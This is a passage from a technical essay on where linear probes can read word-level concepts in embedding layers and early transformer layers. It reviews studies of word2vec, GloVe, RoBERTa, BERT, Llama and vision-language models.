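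But a few hundred dimensions are too few to reproduce the whole PMI table, so word2vec has to compress it. Karkada, Simon and colleagues studied what the compression keeps by replacing word2vec's loss with a close approximation that they could solve exactly. They showed that training learns the strongest patterns of co-occurrence one at a time. On Wikipedia, the first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography, while the words closest to the hundredth had no obvious theme. Vectors from this approximation completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Compressing the PMI table by ordinary least squares gave only 8.4%, so Levy and Goldberg's formula alone does not explain why word2vec works so well.

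The same study found that differences such as man − woman and king − queen consist of a shared part plus a lot of noise. The few strongest patterns contain most of the shared part. Adding dimensions at first captures more of the shared part, but later adds mainly noise. The noise in each difference is a good reason to compute a concept direction from many pairs.

None of this explains why different pairs have similar ratios. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed a model in which text moves at random through a space of meanings, and words close to each other in that space tend to occur together. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, their dot products give the PMI. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that an even spread would make all the main patterns of co-occurrence equally strong, whereas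 their strengths vary widely in Wikipedia.

Korchinski and colleagues describe each word by a list of attributes instead, such as royal or not and feminine or not. They assume that each attribute multiplies the chance of two words occurring together by a factor of its own, whatever the other attributes are. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,k)=\sum_a \log P^{(a)}\big(\alpha_i^{(a)},\alpha_k^{(a)}\big)$$

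Here $\alpha_i^{(a)}$ is the value of attribute $a$ for word $i$. Changing one attribute changes one term by the same amount for every word, so each attribute has its own direction. If being feminine doubles a word's chance of occurring near "her", the log of that chance is log 2 higher for "queen" than for "king", and for "woman" than for "man".

The model also explains an odd earlier finding, that analogies still work after one deletes every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen", because the deletion leaves both words' relations to thousands of others unchanged. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and real attributes satisfy it only in part.

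Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the best-known example of such a direction in 2016. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and extracted the main direction that the differences shared. Words for occupations also varied along this gender direction. The title of their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, is an analogy that the vectors produced. Neither occupation has a gender by definition, so the association must come from how people write. A probe for "female" on such vectors may well give "homemaker" a high score, which would reflect how the corpus uses the word but misrepresent what it means.

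Some concepts need more than one direction to represent. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) shows that the months form a circle in word vectors, because how often two months occur together depends mostly on the time between them. A linear probe can separate the summer months, since a straight line can cut an arc off a circle, but no single direction puts all twelve months in order. Years form a rippled curve, and a linear probe predicts them more precisely when it can use more dimensions.

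Some categories contain others, as "animal" contains "bird". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives from co-occurrence that the strongest patterns should separate broad groups and weaker patterns should separate their subgroups. In word2vec-style vectors for organisms, the second-strongest pattern separated animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. Broad categories should therefore survive compression better than narrow ones.

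### Four kinds of embedding layer

All this applies to vectors trained on a large corpus. Whether a particular model's layer 0 has the same structure depends on where its embedding table came from.

Many older text classifiers use frozen GloVe or word2vec vectors, so their layer 0 has all the structure described above before training starts. A probe there reflects only the embedding method and the corpus used to make the vectors, because training the classifier doesn't change them. Two classifiers with the same frozen vectors, one trained on sentiment and one on topics, give identical probe results at layer 0.

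Others start with the same vectors and fine-tune them on the task. The vectors keep most of their meaning if training is short and the updates are small, but they can shift unevenly. In plain gradient descent, a word's vector changes only when the word occurs in the training data. If "superb" occurs in the reviews and "sublime" does not, only the vector for "superb" changes, even though the two began close together. A direction computed from words in the task data may then fit other words less well.

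A table learned from scratch on a small task starts as random numbers, and the task labels are the only source of meaning. Consider a sentiment classifier that averages the $n$ word vectors of a review, takes the dot product with a weight vector $u$ and converts the result into a probability $p$ that the review is positive. With a label $y$ of 1 or 0 and a step size $\eta$, each occurrence of a word moves its vector by

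$$\Delta w_i=\frac{\eta}{n}\,(y-p)\,u.$$

Each update moves a word's vector along $u$, one way for words from positive reviews and the other way for words from negative reviews, so the table acquires a sentiment direction. Training does not bring "owl" closer to "sparrow" than to "daisy", unless bird names happen to appear mostly in positive reviews. A rare word stays near its random starting point. The case for probing early layers therefore fails here for any concept the task did not require.

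Memorising words can hide this failure, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. If 200 words have random 300-dimensional vectors, a linear probe can almost certainly fit any labels to them, and it will also do well on new sentences that contain the same words. To find out whether the embedding table holds the concept, one has to test the probe on words it was not trained on.

A large language model also starts with a random token table and learns it together with all its other weights, but it learns by predicting tokens in an enormous amount of text. "Glad" and "happy" call for similar predictions about the words around them. If their vectors are similar, whatever the later layers learn about one also works for the other. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified next-token predictor with structural similarities to word2vec, which suggests that the two kinds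 of training organise words in related ways. But a transformer has many layers after its table, so in principle the table could hold arbitrary codes that only identify each token, and the later layers could supply all the meaning.

### Meaning in the token tables of transformers

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) tested that possibility on RoBERTa-base. They took the 768-number vector for each of its 50,265 tokens, before any layer had processed it. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the tokens into 200 clusters by distance and inspected every cluster.

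Seventy-four clusters were set aside, most of them made up of symbols and word pieces. Of the rest, 67 were listed as clear cases of grouping by meaning, including family relations, body parts, clothing and military terms. Other clusters grouped words by capitalisation, part of speech or endings such as "-ing". Some also reflected sentiment, with one centred on words like "horrible" and "disgusting" and another on "fantastic" and "amazing".

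Labels given by eye can reflect wishful thinking, so the second half of the study matters more. In it, Grindrod and Grindrod compared the clusters with published human ratings of words, including ratings of valence, or how pleasant a word is. In the "horrible" cluster, 270 of the 340 rated words (79%) had a valence below 4, compared with 18% of all rated words in the vocabulary. They also drew 100,000 random groups of the same size, and none had a distribution nearly as unlikely.

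By this test, 27 clusters had an unusual distribution of valence and 60 had an unusual distribution of concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive. Some clusters also tested positive for swearing and for the age at which people learn a word. However, the swearing ratings covered few words, and two of the six clusters that tested positive for swearing were sampling errors.

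The results show that the embeddings are not arbitrary codes, at least in this model. They are weaker evidence that the embeddings encode any particular concept. In most clusters, valence was distributed much as in the whole vocabulary, and a cluster may reflect some other property that correlates with the ratings. Clusters also depend on the features that most affect the distances between vectors, such as capitalisation. A linear probe can ignore those features, so it may well detect concepts that the clusters miss.

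In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) computed a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, in the token embedding tables of Google's Gemma 3 models. Each direction was the average difference between the embeddings of ten pairs of antonyms. They then measured how closely 301 words aligned with each direction and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and were moderately weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings and one of 0.3 for about a tenth, so the tables contain much more information about some scales than about others.

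They also showed that the models use these directions. They shifted a word's vector in the embedding table along one scale, then had the model choose between two antonyms to describe the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for instance, also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". This side effect was larger for more closely aligned directions, averaging about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. People's ratings on such scales overlap too, so the overlap is probably part of what the words mean. Even so, a probe for one quality will also partly measure the qualities closely aligned with it.

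Nava and Wyart also found their pattern of broad and then narrow categories in Gemma 2B, in the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. Gemma takes its input embeddings from the same table, so this result is also relevant to layer 0.

### What one vector per word leaves out

A static table has one entry for "bank", so the word's counts mix its financial and river senses. Suppose that 90% of its uses are financial, that "loan" occurs only with the financial sense and that "river" occurs only with the other. Mixing the senses then lowers the log probability of "loan" by log(1/0.9), or 0.11, and that of "river" by log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both senses affect the vector, but the rarer one affects it much less. A probe at layer 0 has to give "bank" the same score in every sentence, so when a concept applies to only one sense, the probe will be wrong about one of them. Korchinski and colleagues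 name "bank" as a case that their theory does not cover, and Nava and Wyart left words with several candidate senses out of their tests, so the evidence for neat directions comes disproportionately from words with one clear meaning.

Rare words have unreliable vectors because their counts are small. If a word were used like "terrible" in the table above but had only 200 context words in total, we would expect it to occur near "loved" once. One more chance occurrence would double that count and shift its logarithm by 0.69, a third of the 2.08 difference between "wonderful" and "terrible". GloVe's weighting stops such counts from distorting the other vectors, but the rare word's own vector is still based on too little data.

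Many rare words do not have their own vector in a transformer because the tokenizer splits them into pieces, as it did with "unhappiness". At layer 0, no piece has any information about the others. Some pieces carry meaning. RoBERTa has one cluster for endings of place names, such as "ville" and "ford", and another for scholarly endings such as "ologists". But a piece like "h" belongs to thousands of words. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) clustered words by their vectors at BERT's embedding layer, averaging the pieces of any split word. In many of the clusters, the words merely shared a string of letters. The same layer still matched groups of words with related meanings better than BERT's top layers did. Kozlowski and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the 59 of their original 360 words that were not single tokens, so their correlations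 don't cover words that the tokenizer splits.

Antonyms cause a different problem, because they occur in many of the same contexts. Both "wonderful" and "terrible" describe films, meals and weather, so most of their probability ratios are close to 1 and their vectors lie close together. In a simplified space with two axes, one for how strongly a word is associated with judging things and one for sentiment, "wonderful" might be (3, 1), "terrible" (3, −1) and "sunshine" (0, 1). The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 0.8 between "wonderful" and "terrible" but only 0.32 between "wonderful" and "sunshine". A search for the nearest neighbours of "wonderful" would therefore return "terrible" before "sunshine", but a probe along the sentiment axis would still separate positive from negative words perfectly.

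RoBERTa's table shows both effects. It has separate clusters for "horrible" and "fantastic", but another cluster groups "excitement" with "sadness" and "anxiety", presumably because all three name feelings. Sentiment contributes less than topic to the distances between those three vectors, but they may still encode it. A linear probe can detect sentiment even if it makes only a small difference to the vectors, as long as that difference is consistent and noise does not drown it out.

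## Why early layers suit word-level concepts in text models

The case for probing a text model at an early layer rests on three premises:

1. The concept is lexical, so the words themselves reveal it, whatever their order or context.
2. The embedding table already encodes the concept in a form that a linear probe can read.
3. Later layers blend each word with its context and turn towards predicting the output, which can make the word's own meaning harder to read.

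One might conclude from these premises that an early layer is enough, or that it is best. Let $A_\ell$ be a probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ on words it was not trained on, and let $\tau$ be the accuracy needed. An early layer $e$ is enough if $A_e \ge \tau$, and best if $A_e \ge A_\ell$ for every layer $\ell$.

The first two premises alone support the claim of "enough". The claim of "best" requires the third premise and also requires that the loss from blending outweigh any gain from the first few blocks, which may help a probe by, for example, joining the pieces of a split word. If the gain is larger, accuracy peaks somewhere after layer 0.

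### A sentiment classifier on GloVe vectors

Captum, an open-source library for interpreting neural networks, has a tutorial that applies TCAV to text. The model is a small convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. It takes seven tokens at a time and looks up a 50-dimensional GloVe vector for each. Three sets of 100 filters then slide over the vectors. The filters cover three neighbouring words at a time in the first set, four in the second and five in the third. The network keeps each filter's highest response and computes a sentiment score from the 300 results.

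At position $t$, a filter of width 4 computes

$$r_t=\max\Big(0,\;b+\sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j\cdot e_{t+j}\Big),$$

where $e_t$ is the vector of the word at that position and the $w_j$ are learned weights. If all four $w_j$ point along a sentiment direction in the GloVe vectors, the filter adds up the sentiment of four words. If they differ, it can also respond to word order, such as "not" followed by "good".

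The tutorial tests a concept called "positive adjectives". Its examples are words and short phrases such as "so good" or "fantastic", padded with full stops. The neutral examples are random fragments of verse. One linear classifier learns to separate the two groups at the convolution of width 4, and another at the convolution of width 5. The TCAV scores at both convolutions are high for three positive sentences, such as "A terrific film so far !", and low for three negative ones, such as "It is a terrible movie !".

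The two convolutions run in parallel. Both read the word vectors directly, and neither receives the other's output, so their agreement doesn't show that the concept is readable early and stays readable in deeper layers. The tutorial never tests the embedding layer. Comparing depths in this network would require probing the word vectors, one of the convolutions and the 300 pooled responses, which follow one another.

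The classifiers may also have learned to detect punctuation instead of the concepts, because most positive examples consist largely of full stops and the verse does not. The tutorial repeats the test with five neutral sets, but all five are verse, so the repetition cannot expose this problem. Neutral words with the same full stops around them would make a better comparison.

The statistical test also cannot show whether a direction represents the intended concept. It compares the positive concept's scores with the neutral concept's. A linear classifier for two groups has only one boundary, so the neutral direction is the positive direction reversed. If no sensitivity is exactly zero, the neutral score is therefore 1 minus the positive score. When the positive direction scores 1 in all five runs, the neutral direction scores 0, so the scores will differ whether the positive direction represents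 praise or punctuation. With three sentences per class, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The first two premises are still plausible for this concept. Someone could list positive adjectives without reading any reviews, and GloVe vectors encode sentiment. But the support for an early layer comes from what is known about GloVe, since the tutorial's scores would be much the same even if depth mattered a lot.

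### Tasks that sound lexical but need context

A quick test of the first premise is whether a person could label each text from an unordered list of its words. The concept "contains a positive adjective" passes this test. But a person couldn't reliably label the sentiment of "It was not a good movie", another of Captum's negative sentences, because the list would include "good" without showing that "not" applies to it.

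Several well-known studies of lexical semantics use tasks that fail this test. *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses a 32-layer version of Llama 2 to decide whether a word, such as "bank", has the same meaning in two sentences. The answer is yes if the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors exceeds a threshold. At layer 0 the two vectors are identical, so their similarity is always 1 and every pair gets the same answer. That is no more accurate than guessing, which is right half the time.

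Llama 2's accuracy peaked at 63.6%, at layer 11. It was limited partly because Llama 2 processes text from left to right. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" contains nothing about the river, because "river" comes later. Liu and colleagues therefore entered each sentence twice in a row and took the word's vector from the second copy, which raised the peak to 68.1%, at layer 8. People score about 80%. BERT-large, which uses context from both directions, reached 71.0%, but only at layer 22 of 24.

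Liu and colleagues conclude that the lower layers of Llama 2 encode lexical semantics. The peaks are at relative depths of 0.34 and 0.25, earlier than BERT's 0.92. But the task is impossible at layer 0, so it cannot show that layer 0 is a good place to look for word meaning. The study also covers only one left-to-right model.

Lexical substitution, the task of suggesting replacements for a word in a sentence, also needs context. For example, "outstanding" can replace "great" in "He is a great artist". *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (Wada, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) compared the word's vector in the sentence with vectors for 30,000 candidate words, each averaged over many other sentences. Middle layers worked best in every model tested, with a peak at layer 16 in BERT, and the last layer did very poorly. At layer 0, "great" would get the same substitutes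 in "a great artist" as in "a great distance".

Wada and colleagues give the same explanation. They contrast their result with earlier work by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who found that the first quarter of the layers worked best for judging the similarity of words without context. The two results are compatible if the best layer depends on how much context the task requires.

Researchers who study lexical change try to identify words whose meanings have changed between two periods. In *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, Periti and Tahmasebi (2024) ranked words by the average distance between each word's vectors in older and newer texts, then compared the ranking with human judgments. At layer 0, this distance is zero for every word, apart from any effect of position, so it can't be used to rank them.

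In Chinese, layer 4 of a 12-layer BERT had a correlation of 0.747 with human judgments, compared with 0.656 for the last layer. But layers 8 to 10 did best on average across languages. In English, summing the vectors from layers 2, 4, 5 and 8 gave a correlation of 0.692, up from 0.563 for the last layer, though no combination was best across languages and models. Periti and Tahmasebi recommend a middle layer, such as layer 8, over the last one.

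None of this is evidence against using early layers for concepts like "positive adjectives", because the first premise is false for all three tasks. However, a study with "lexical" in its title may provide no evidence about layer 0.

### What accuracy at layer 0 proves

The second premise is that the embedding table already encodes the concept linearly. The most extensive recent measurements seem to support this strongly. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 transformers for the inflection of words in sentences (such as past tense or plural) and for their lexeme, the dictionary word that forms like "walk" and "walked" share. At layer 0, linear probes identified the inflection of English words correctly about 90 to 94% of the time.

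They also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task with random labels, which makes this much less impressive. Subtracting the selectivity they report from the accuracy gives the probe's accuracy on those labels:

| Model | Depth | Real inflection labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0% | 93.4% | 58.6% |
| BERT-base | 25% | 97.1% | 48.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 93.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
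| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25% | 97.1% | 45.5% |

A probe can predict random labels only by memorising them, so an accuracy of 87.1% means that most words in the test set also occurred in the training set. Memorising is easy at layer 0 of Llama-3-8B, where every occurrence of a word form has the same vector of 4,096 numbers. A probe could also reach 91% on the real labels by memorising, even if the embedding table had no direction for "past tense".

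Such a direction may well exist, but this accuracy is not evidence for it. Kozlowski and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 are more convincing here, because ten pairs of antonyms per direction left little to memorise.

The premise is also weaker for words that the tokenizer splits. Li and Subramani tested word analogies using only vectors from the embedding layer. They compared single whole-word vectors with vectors made by combining those of each word's pieces. In every model, the expected answer ranked much higher with whole-word vectors. Most of their probes' errors were also on rare lexemes and rare inflections.

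None of this matters much for a classifier with frozen GloVe vectors, because GloVe gives each whole word its own vector and other research has studied those vectors in detail. In a large language model, the premise is safest for common words that are single tokens. For other words, testing a probe on new words is the only way to check it.

### What later layers do to a word's identity

The third premise combines two processes, and the first is blending. As attention adds information from other tokens to a word's vector, it should become harder to tell which word the vector started from. Li and Subramani's results for lexemes show this happening:

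| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.840 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.530 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.914 | 0.805 | 0.673 | 0.482 | 0.309 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |

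The numbers are the share of English lexemes that a linear probe identified at each relative depth. Accuracy fell most in Turkish, from about 0.95 to 0.25. Li and Subramani also probed the attention outputs separately from the residual stream. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy dropped to between 0.2 and 0.4 on the attention outputs but stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 on the residual stream. This fits the idea that attention mostly brings in information about other words, while the stream preserves information about the word itself.

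In the first three models the decline is steady, but in the other three accuracy dips, partly recovers and then drops again at the end. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a different test in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They trained a linear probe at every layer of several Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, among others, to recover the exact input token. The token was easiest to recover in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. It then became easier to recover for a while, before becoming harder again near the output.

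*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) supports this with a third measurement, a score based on cosine similarity for how strongly a layer's vectors reflect the identity of the word. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, the score falls from 0.911 at layer 0 to 0.262 at layer 10, then climbs to 0.476 by layer 20. So word identity fades fairly steadily with depth in BERT-base and GPT-2, but not in many newer models.

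A more serious problem for the third premise is that a word's identity differs from its meaning. Suppose a block moves the vectors for "superb", "wonderful" and "fantastic" so close together that a probe can no longer distinguish them. That would hurt a probe for word identity but might help a probe for positive adjectives. Li and Subramani's data show a similar pattern for inflection. While lexeme accuracy in BERT-base fell from 86% to 51%, inflection accuracy rose from 93% to 98% halfway through the network and was still 95% at the end. Inflection accuracy at the last layer was at least 90% in every English model.

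Li and Subramani are cautious about the lexeme results. Lexemes are harder to predict than inflections because there are far more of them, and frequency explains many of the errors. Selectivity for lexemes was also low throughout, never above 0.19 in English, so the probes were largely recognising familiar word forms. The decline shows that word forms become harder to recognise with depth, but it is much weaker evidence about a category that thousands of words share.

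Rizwan and colleagues also found a side effect of encoding word identity in the early layers. They collected sets of an original sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a sentence that reuses the original's words but means something else. For example, a set might include "the dog chased the cat", "the cat fled from the dog" and "the cat chased the dog". Only the later layers reliably placed the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the third sentence.

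Early vectors mostly reflect which words a sentence contains. This is fine for a lexical concept, but it creates a risk when there are few examples. If half of the positive examples contain "great", a direction computed from an early layer may just detect that word. Testing the direction on positive words absent from the examples would reveal this.

### The turn towards prediction

Second, a language model's last layers have to produce a prediction. A left-to-right model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token, so late in the network that vector should contain more information about the next word and less about the current one.

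Liu and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 with their repeated sentences. In the second copy of "the bank of the river", the model has already seen the whole phrase, so at the word "the" it has a good chance of predicting "bank". When they used the vector at "the" to judge the meaning of "bank", accuracy rose steadily with depth, but when they used the vector at "bank" itself, accuracy rose and then fell. By the upper layers, the position before a word revealed about as much of its meaning as the word's own position.

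They saw the same steady rise with a prompt that asks for the word's meaning in one word and ends in a colon. The vector at the colon reached 72.7% at layer 21, the best result of all their Llama 2 tests. A colon by itself contains no information about "bank", so everything the vector held about the word must have come from earlier tokens.

If prediction is the cause, the decline should be milder in models that predict a hidden word at its own position. BERT is such a model, and its best layer in this task was close to the end. Among the models Wada and colleagues used for substitution, performance fell especially sharply towards the last layers of MPNet, SpanBERT and the decoder of BART. They attribute the drop in SpanBERT and BART's decoder to their training, which uses the last layer's vector to predict neighbouring words.

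This is good evidence against probing the last few layers of a left-to-right model, but it does not favour layer 0 over layer 5. The shift towards predicting the next token happens late in the network, so every layer in the first half remains a candidate.

### Where word meaning is easiest to read

The remaining question is whether the first blocks help a probe more than they hurt it. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) compared the layers of 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a single language. At every layer, they computed one vector per word by averaging over up to 100 sentences containing it. They then tested these vectors on standard tasks for evaluating word vectors, including ranking word pairs by similarity, completing analogies and finding a word's translation after aligning the vectors of two languages.

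| Task | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, English | 0.503 | 0.513 (layer 1) | 0.390 |
| Word similarity, Finnish | 0.445 | 0.466 (layer 1) | 0.286 |
| Analogies, English | 0.220 | 0.293 (layers 2 and 4) | 0.229 |
| Translation, English–German | 0.310 | 0.400 (layer 3) | 0.287 |
| Translation, German–Finnish | 0.211 | 0.303 (layer 5) | 0.236 |

Every peak falls between layers 1 and 5, and none at layer 0, the embedding table. Layer 0 reaches 98% of the best score for English word similarity, but only 75% for analogies and 70% for translation between German and Finnish. On those last two tasks, even the last layer, layer 12, does slightly better than layer 0.

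Vulić and colleagues found that averaging the lower layers, starting from layer 0, worked better than using any single layer. They warn that layer 0 alone gives suboptimal word vectors in many settings. Their results support the claim that word meaning is concentrated in the lower layers, but not the claim that it is easiest to use at layer 0, before the first block.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to probes. Averaging a word's vector over many sentences removes most of what any one sentence contributed, which should make the later layers look better than they would with vectors from single sentences. Most of the tasks also compare whole vectors by cosine similarity, so the best layer for a trained probe may be different.

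In *Latte-Mix*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) also found that the lower layers of BERT-base did better than the upper ones on analogies, and on sentence similarity when they averaged the vectors of all the tokens. On one set of sentence pairs, plain GloVe averages had a correlation of 0.62 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.47 for averages from BERT's last layer. On another set, BERT was slightly ahead, at 0.58 against 0.55.

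In every model, Li and Subramani's inflection probes were also more accurate at a quarter of the network's depth than at layer 0. This is probably partly because inflection depends partly on context. "Walked" is a past tense in "she walked" and a participle in "she has walked", and English infinitives often look the same as present-tense forms. A few blocks after layer 0, the vector can include information from the neighbouring "has" or "to", which helps a probe tell these uses apart. Many concepts that seem lexical have a few ambiguous words like this, and the first blocks help distinguish their uses.

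*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) reports the most direct test for concepts such as "positive" or "concrete". It used linear probes to predict 58 properties of English words in ten transformers. Most of the properties came from experiments or surveys, including how pleasant a word is, how concrete it is and how early people learn it. Each word counted as one example, and the probes had to predict values for words outside the training set. Memorising words therefore could not help, whereas it makes the accuracy figures for inflection hard to interpret.

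The properties followed a fairly consistent order across models. Word frequency was easiest to read in early layers, while pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning peaked later. This counts somewhat against the view that early layers are best, since pleasantness is very close to the concept in Captum's tutorial. Even a property of single words that is defined without context can be easier to read beyond the early layers.

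Blending does not seem to be the problem that the third premise suggests, either. Tikhomirova and Wulff presented each word alone, in the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and in 50 ordinary sentences, averaging the vectors across the sentences. Context made all 58 properties easier to read. The best layers were later for words alone than with context, even though there was no surrounding text to blend in. Some of the processing that makes a word's meaning readable must therefore happen inside the blocks, possibly in the MLPs, which transform each vector separately.

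The final layers did badly, as their turn towards prediction would suggest. After correcting for performance on shuffled values, the last layer was never the best. The last fifth of the layers contained fewer than 1% of the best layers in left-to-right models and 7% (30% without the correction) in models that read in both directions. This difference fits the idea that predicting the next word displaces information about the current one, though its size depends on the measure.

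The same study is more encouraging if an early layer only needs to be adequate. With context, probes kept 80 to 90% of their best score over large parts of the network, so the exact layer often matters little. But this varied by model. RoBERTa-large had a broad plateau, whereas Qwen3-32B peaked sharply in the middle layers and fell off steeply towards both ends. An early layer that works well in RoBERTa-large could miss much of the same information in Qwen3-32B.

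## Comparing text and image models directly

A probe can often read word-level concepts near the start of a text model, but it usually can't recognise an object until many layers into an image model. This might be because words, unlike patches of pixels, are already symbols for concepts. But the input format also differs, since text usually arrives encoded as word vectors and images arrive as raw pixels. Ordinary text and image models differ in both ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

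Two less common kinds of input complete the comparison:

| | Raw input | Input that is already encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Characters | Word vectors |
| Image | Pixels | Output of a vision encoder |

Whether language or encoding makes the difference, concepts should be readable in early layers from word vectors and in late layers from pixels. The two explanations disagree only about characters and encoded images. If language makes the difference, concepts should be readable early from characters and late from encoded images, and if encoding does, the reverse. Evidence on these two inputs is therefore the most useful for choosing between the explanations.

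### Capsule Lens

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) make the largest direct comparison in *Capsule Lens*. They estimate the region of activation space that a concept occupies, rather than a direction that separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. They take the activations of 50 inputs with the concept, scale each to length 1 and average them to get the direction of the region's axis. They measure an activation's distance from the axis as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two. The region, which they call a capsule, is a cone with the tip and the far end cut off. It contains every point that is no further from the axis than the furthest of the 50 examples and whose length is between those of the shortest and the longest.

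Across all models and concepts, the capsules contained 94% of new examples of their concept. That alone proves little, since a region covering the whole space would contain 100%. Tang and colleagues therefore compare $\rho_+$, the share of new inputs with the concept that fall inside the capsule, with $\rho_-$, the share of inputs without it that do:

$$\text{separation}=\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_++\rho_-}$$

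The score is 0.5 if the capsule admits both groups equally often and 1 if it admits only inputs with the concept.

The 1,000 visual concepts come from photographs in which people drew boxes around objects and regions and named them. The text concepts are either lexical or labelled. A lexical concept is a set of occurrences of one word, or of a few related words, in different contexts. About 1,000 of these come from general text and 18 from school mathematics problems. The 43 labelled concepts are categories of meaning that human annotators assigned to words.

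The image models include CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and two vision-language models, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. A vision-language model passes a picture through a vision encoder, converts the result with a small network called a projector, and feeds it to a language model alongside the text. The table shows separation scores averaged over layers.

| Model and part | Concepts | Separation |
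|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Visual | 0.551 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Visual | 0.533 |
| LLaVA, vision encoder (patches) | Visual | 0.506 |
| LLaVA, vision encoder (summary token) | Visual | 0.530 |
| LLaVA, projector | Visual | 0.503 |
| LLaVA, language model | Visual | 0.505 |
| Qwen2-VL, vision encoder | Visual | 0.504 |
| Qwen2-VL, language model | Visual | 0.507 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (text only) | Lexical, general | 0.786 |
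| Qwen2.5-1.5B (text only) | Lexical, mathematics | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (text only) | Labelled | 0.566 |

A capsule with the average scores for general lexical concepts would contain 95% of the concept's occurrences and about 26% of other occurrences. For photographs in Qwen2-VL's language model, the figures would be 95% and 92%.

Separation scores rose sharply towards the last layers in several image encoders, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B they generally fell towards the later layers, most of all for lexical concepts. Training seems to cause the late rise in image encoders. When Tang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch, the capsules in its last block narrowed from an average distance limit of about 0.61 to 0.28, while those in blocks 2 to 8 widened.

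The text and image comparisons differ in their concepts as well as their kind of input, so they support probing text early and images late less strongly than they appear to. A word occurrence is a much easier target than an object somewhere in a photograph. At layer 0, a word's vector is the same in every context, so the capsule for a single word shrinks to a point and separates that word from all others before any block has run. As blocks add context, the point spreads into a cloud and the score drops. The falling scores may therefore reflect only a loss of word identity, not of word meaning.

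Photographs have no such advantage. For each object, Tang and colleagues kept the 100 pictures in which its box was largest, yet the median box still filled only 30% of the picture. The rest of the picture shows other things, which may also appear in pictures without the object. Some of the visual concepts, such as "behind", "ready" and "west", are hardly objects.

The labelled concepts are a fairer comparison, because each can cover many different words. Their score of 0.566 is only 0.015 above that of the smaller CLIP model. Within the text model, general lexical concepts score 0.22 higher than labelled ones. The type of concept therefore affected the score much more than whether the model used images or text.

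### Images and text in one model

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran both text and images through one vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. They trained linear probes on the vectors of single tokens (word pieces or image patches) and scored each input by its highest-scoring token. For each concept, they then found the layer with the best F1 score, which combines the share of true cases the probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect F1 score is 1.

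Image concepts mostly peaked at about 78 to 90% of the model's depth. Text concepts also tended to peak late, but their peaks were more spread out, and some came much earlier. The contrast is far milder than in Capsule Lens, probably because of the choice of concepts. The image concepts were objects, parts and materials, such as "bus", "beak" and "leather". The text concepts included counterclaims and rebuttals in school essays, 14 emotions in online comments, and nine topics in reviews of an Apple operating system. Nobody could reliably spot a rebuttal from an unordered list of its words, so a late peak is expected. "Download" and "mail", two of the review topics, are much closer to lexical concepts. They may have peaked early, but Goldberg and colleagues report the peaks by data set, not by concept.

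Some of the spread may be noise. The main data sets had only 25 text concepts, compared with more than 130 for images, and the scores for text were mostly less certain. Uncertain scores make the best layer harder to identify, which would scatter the peaks even if all the concepts were easiest to read at the same depth.

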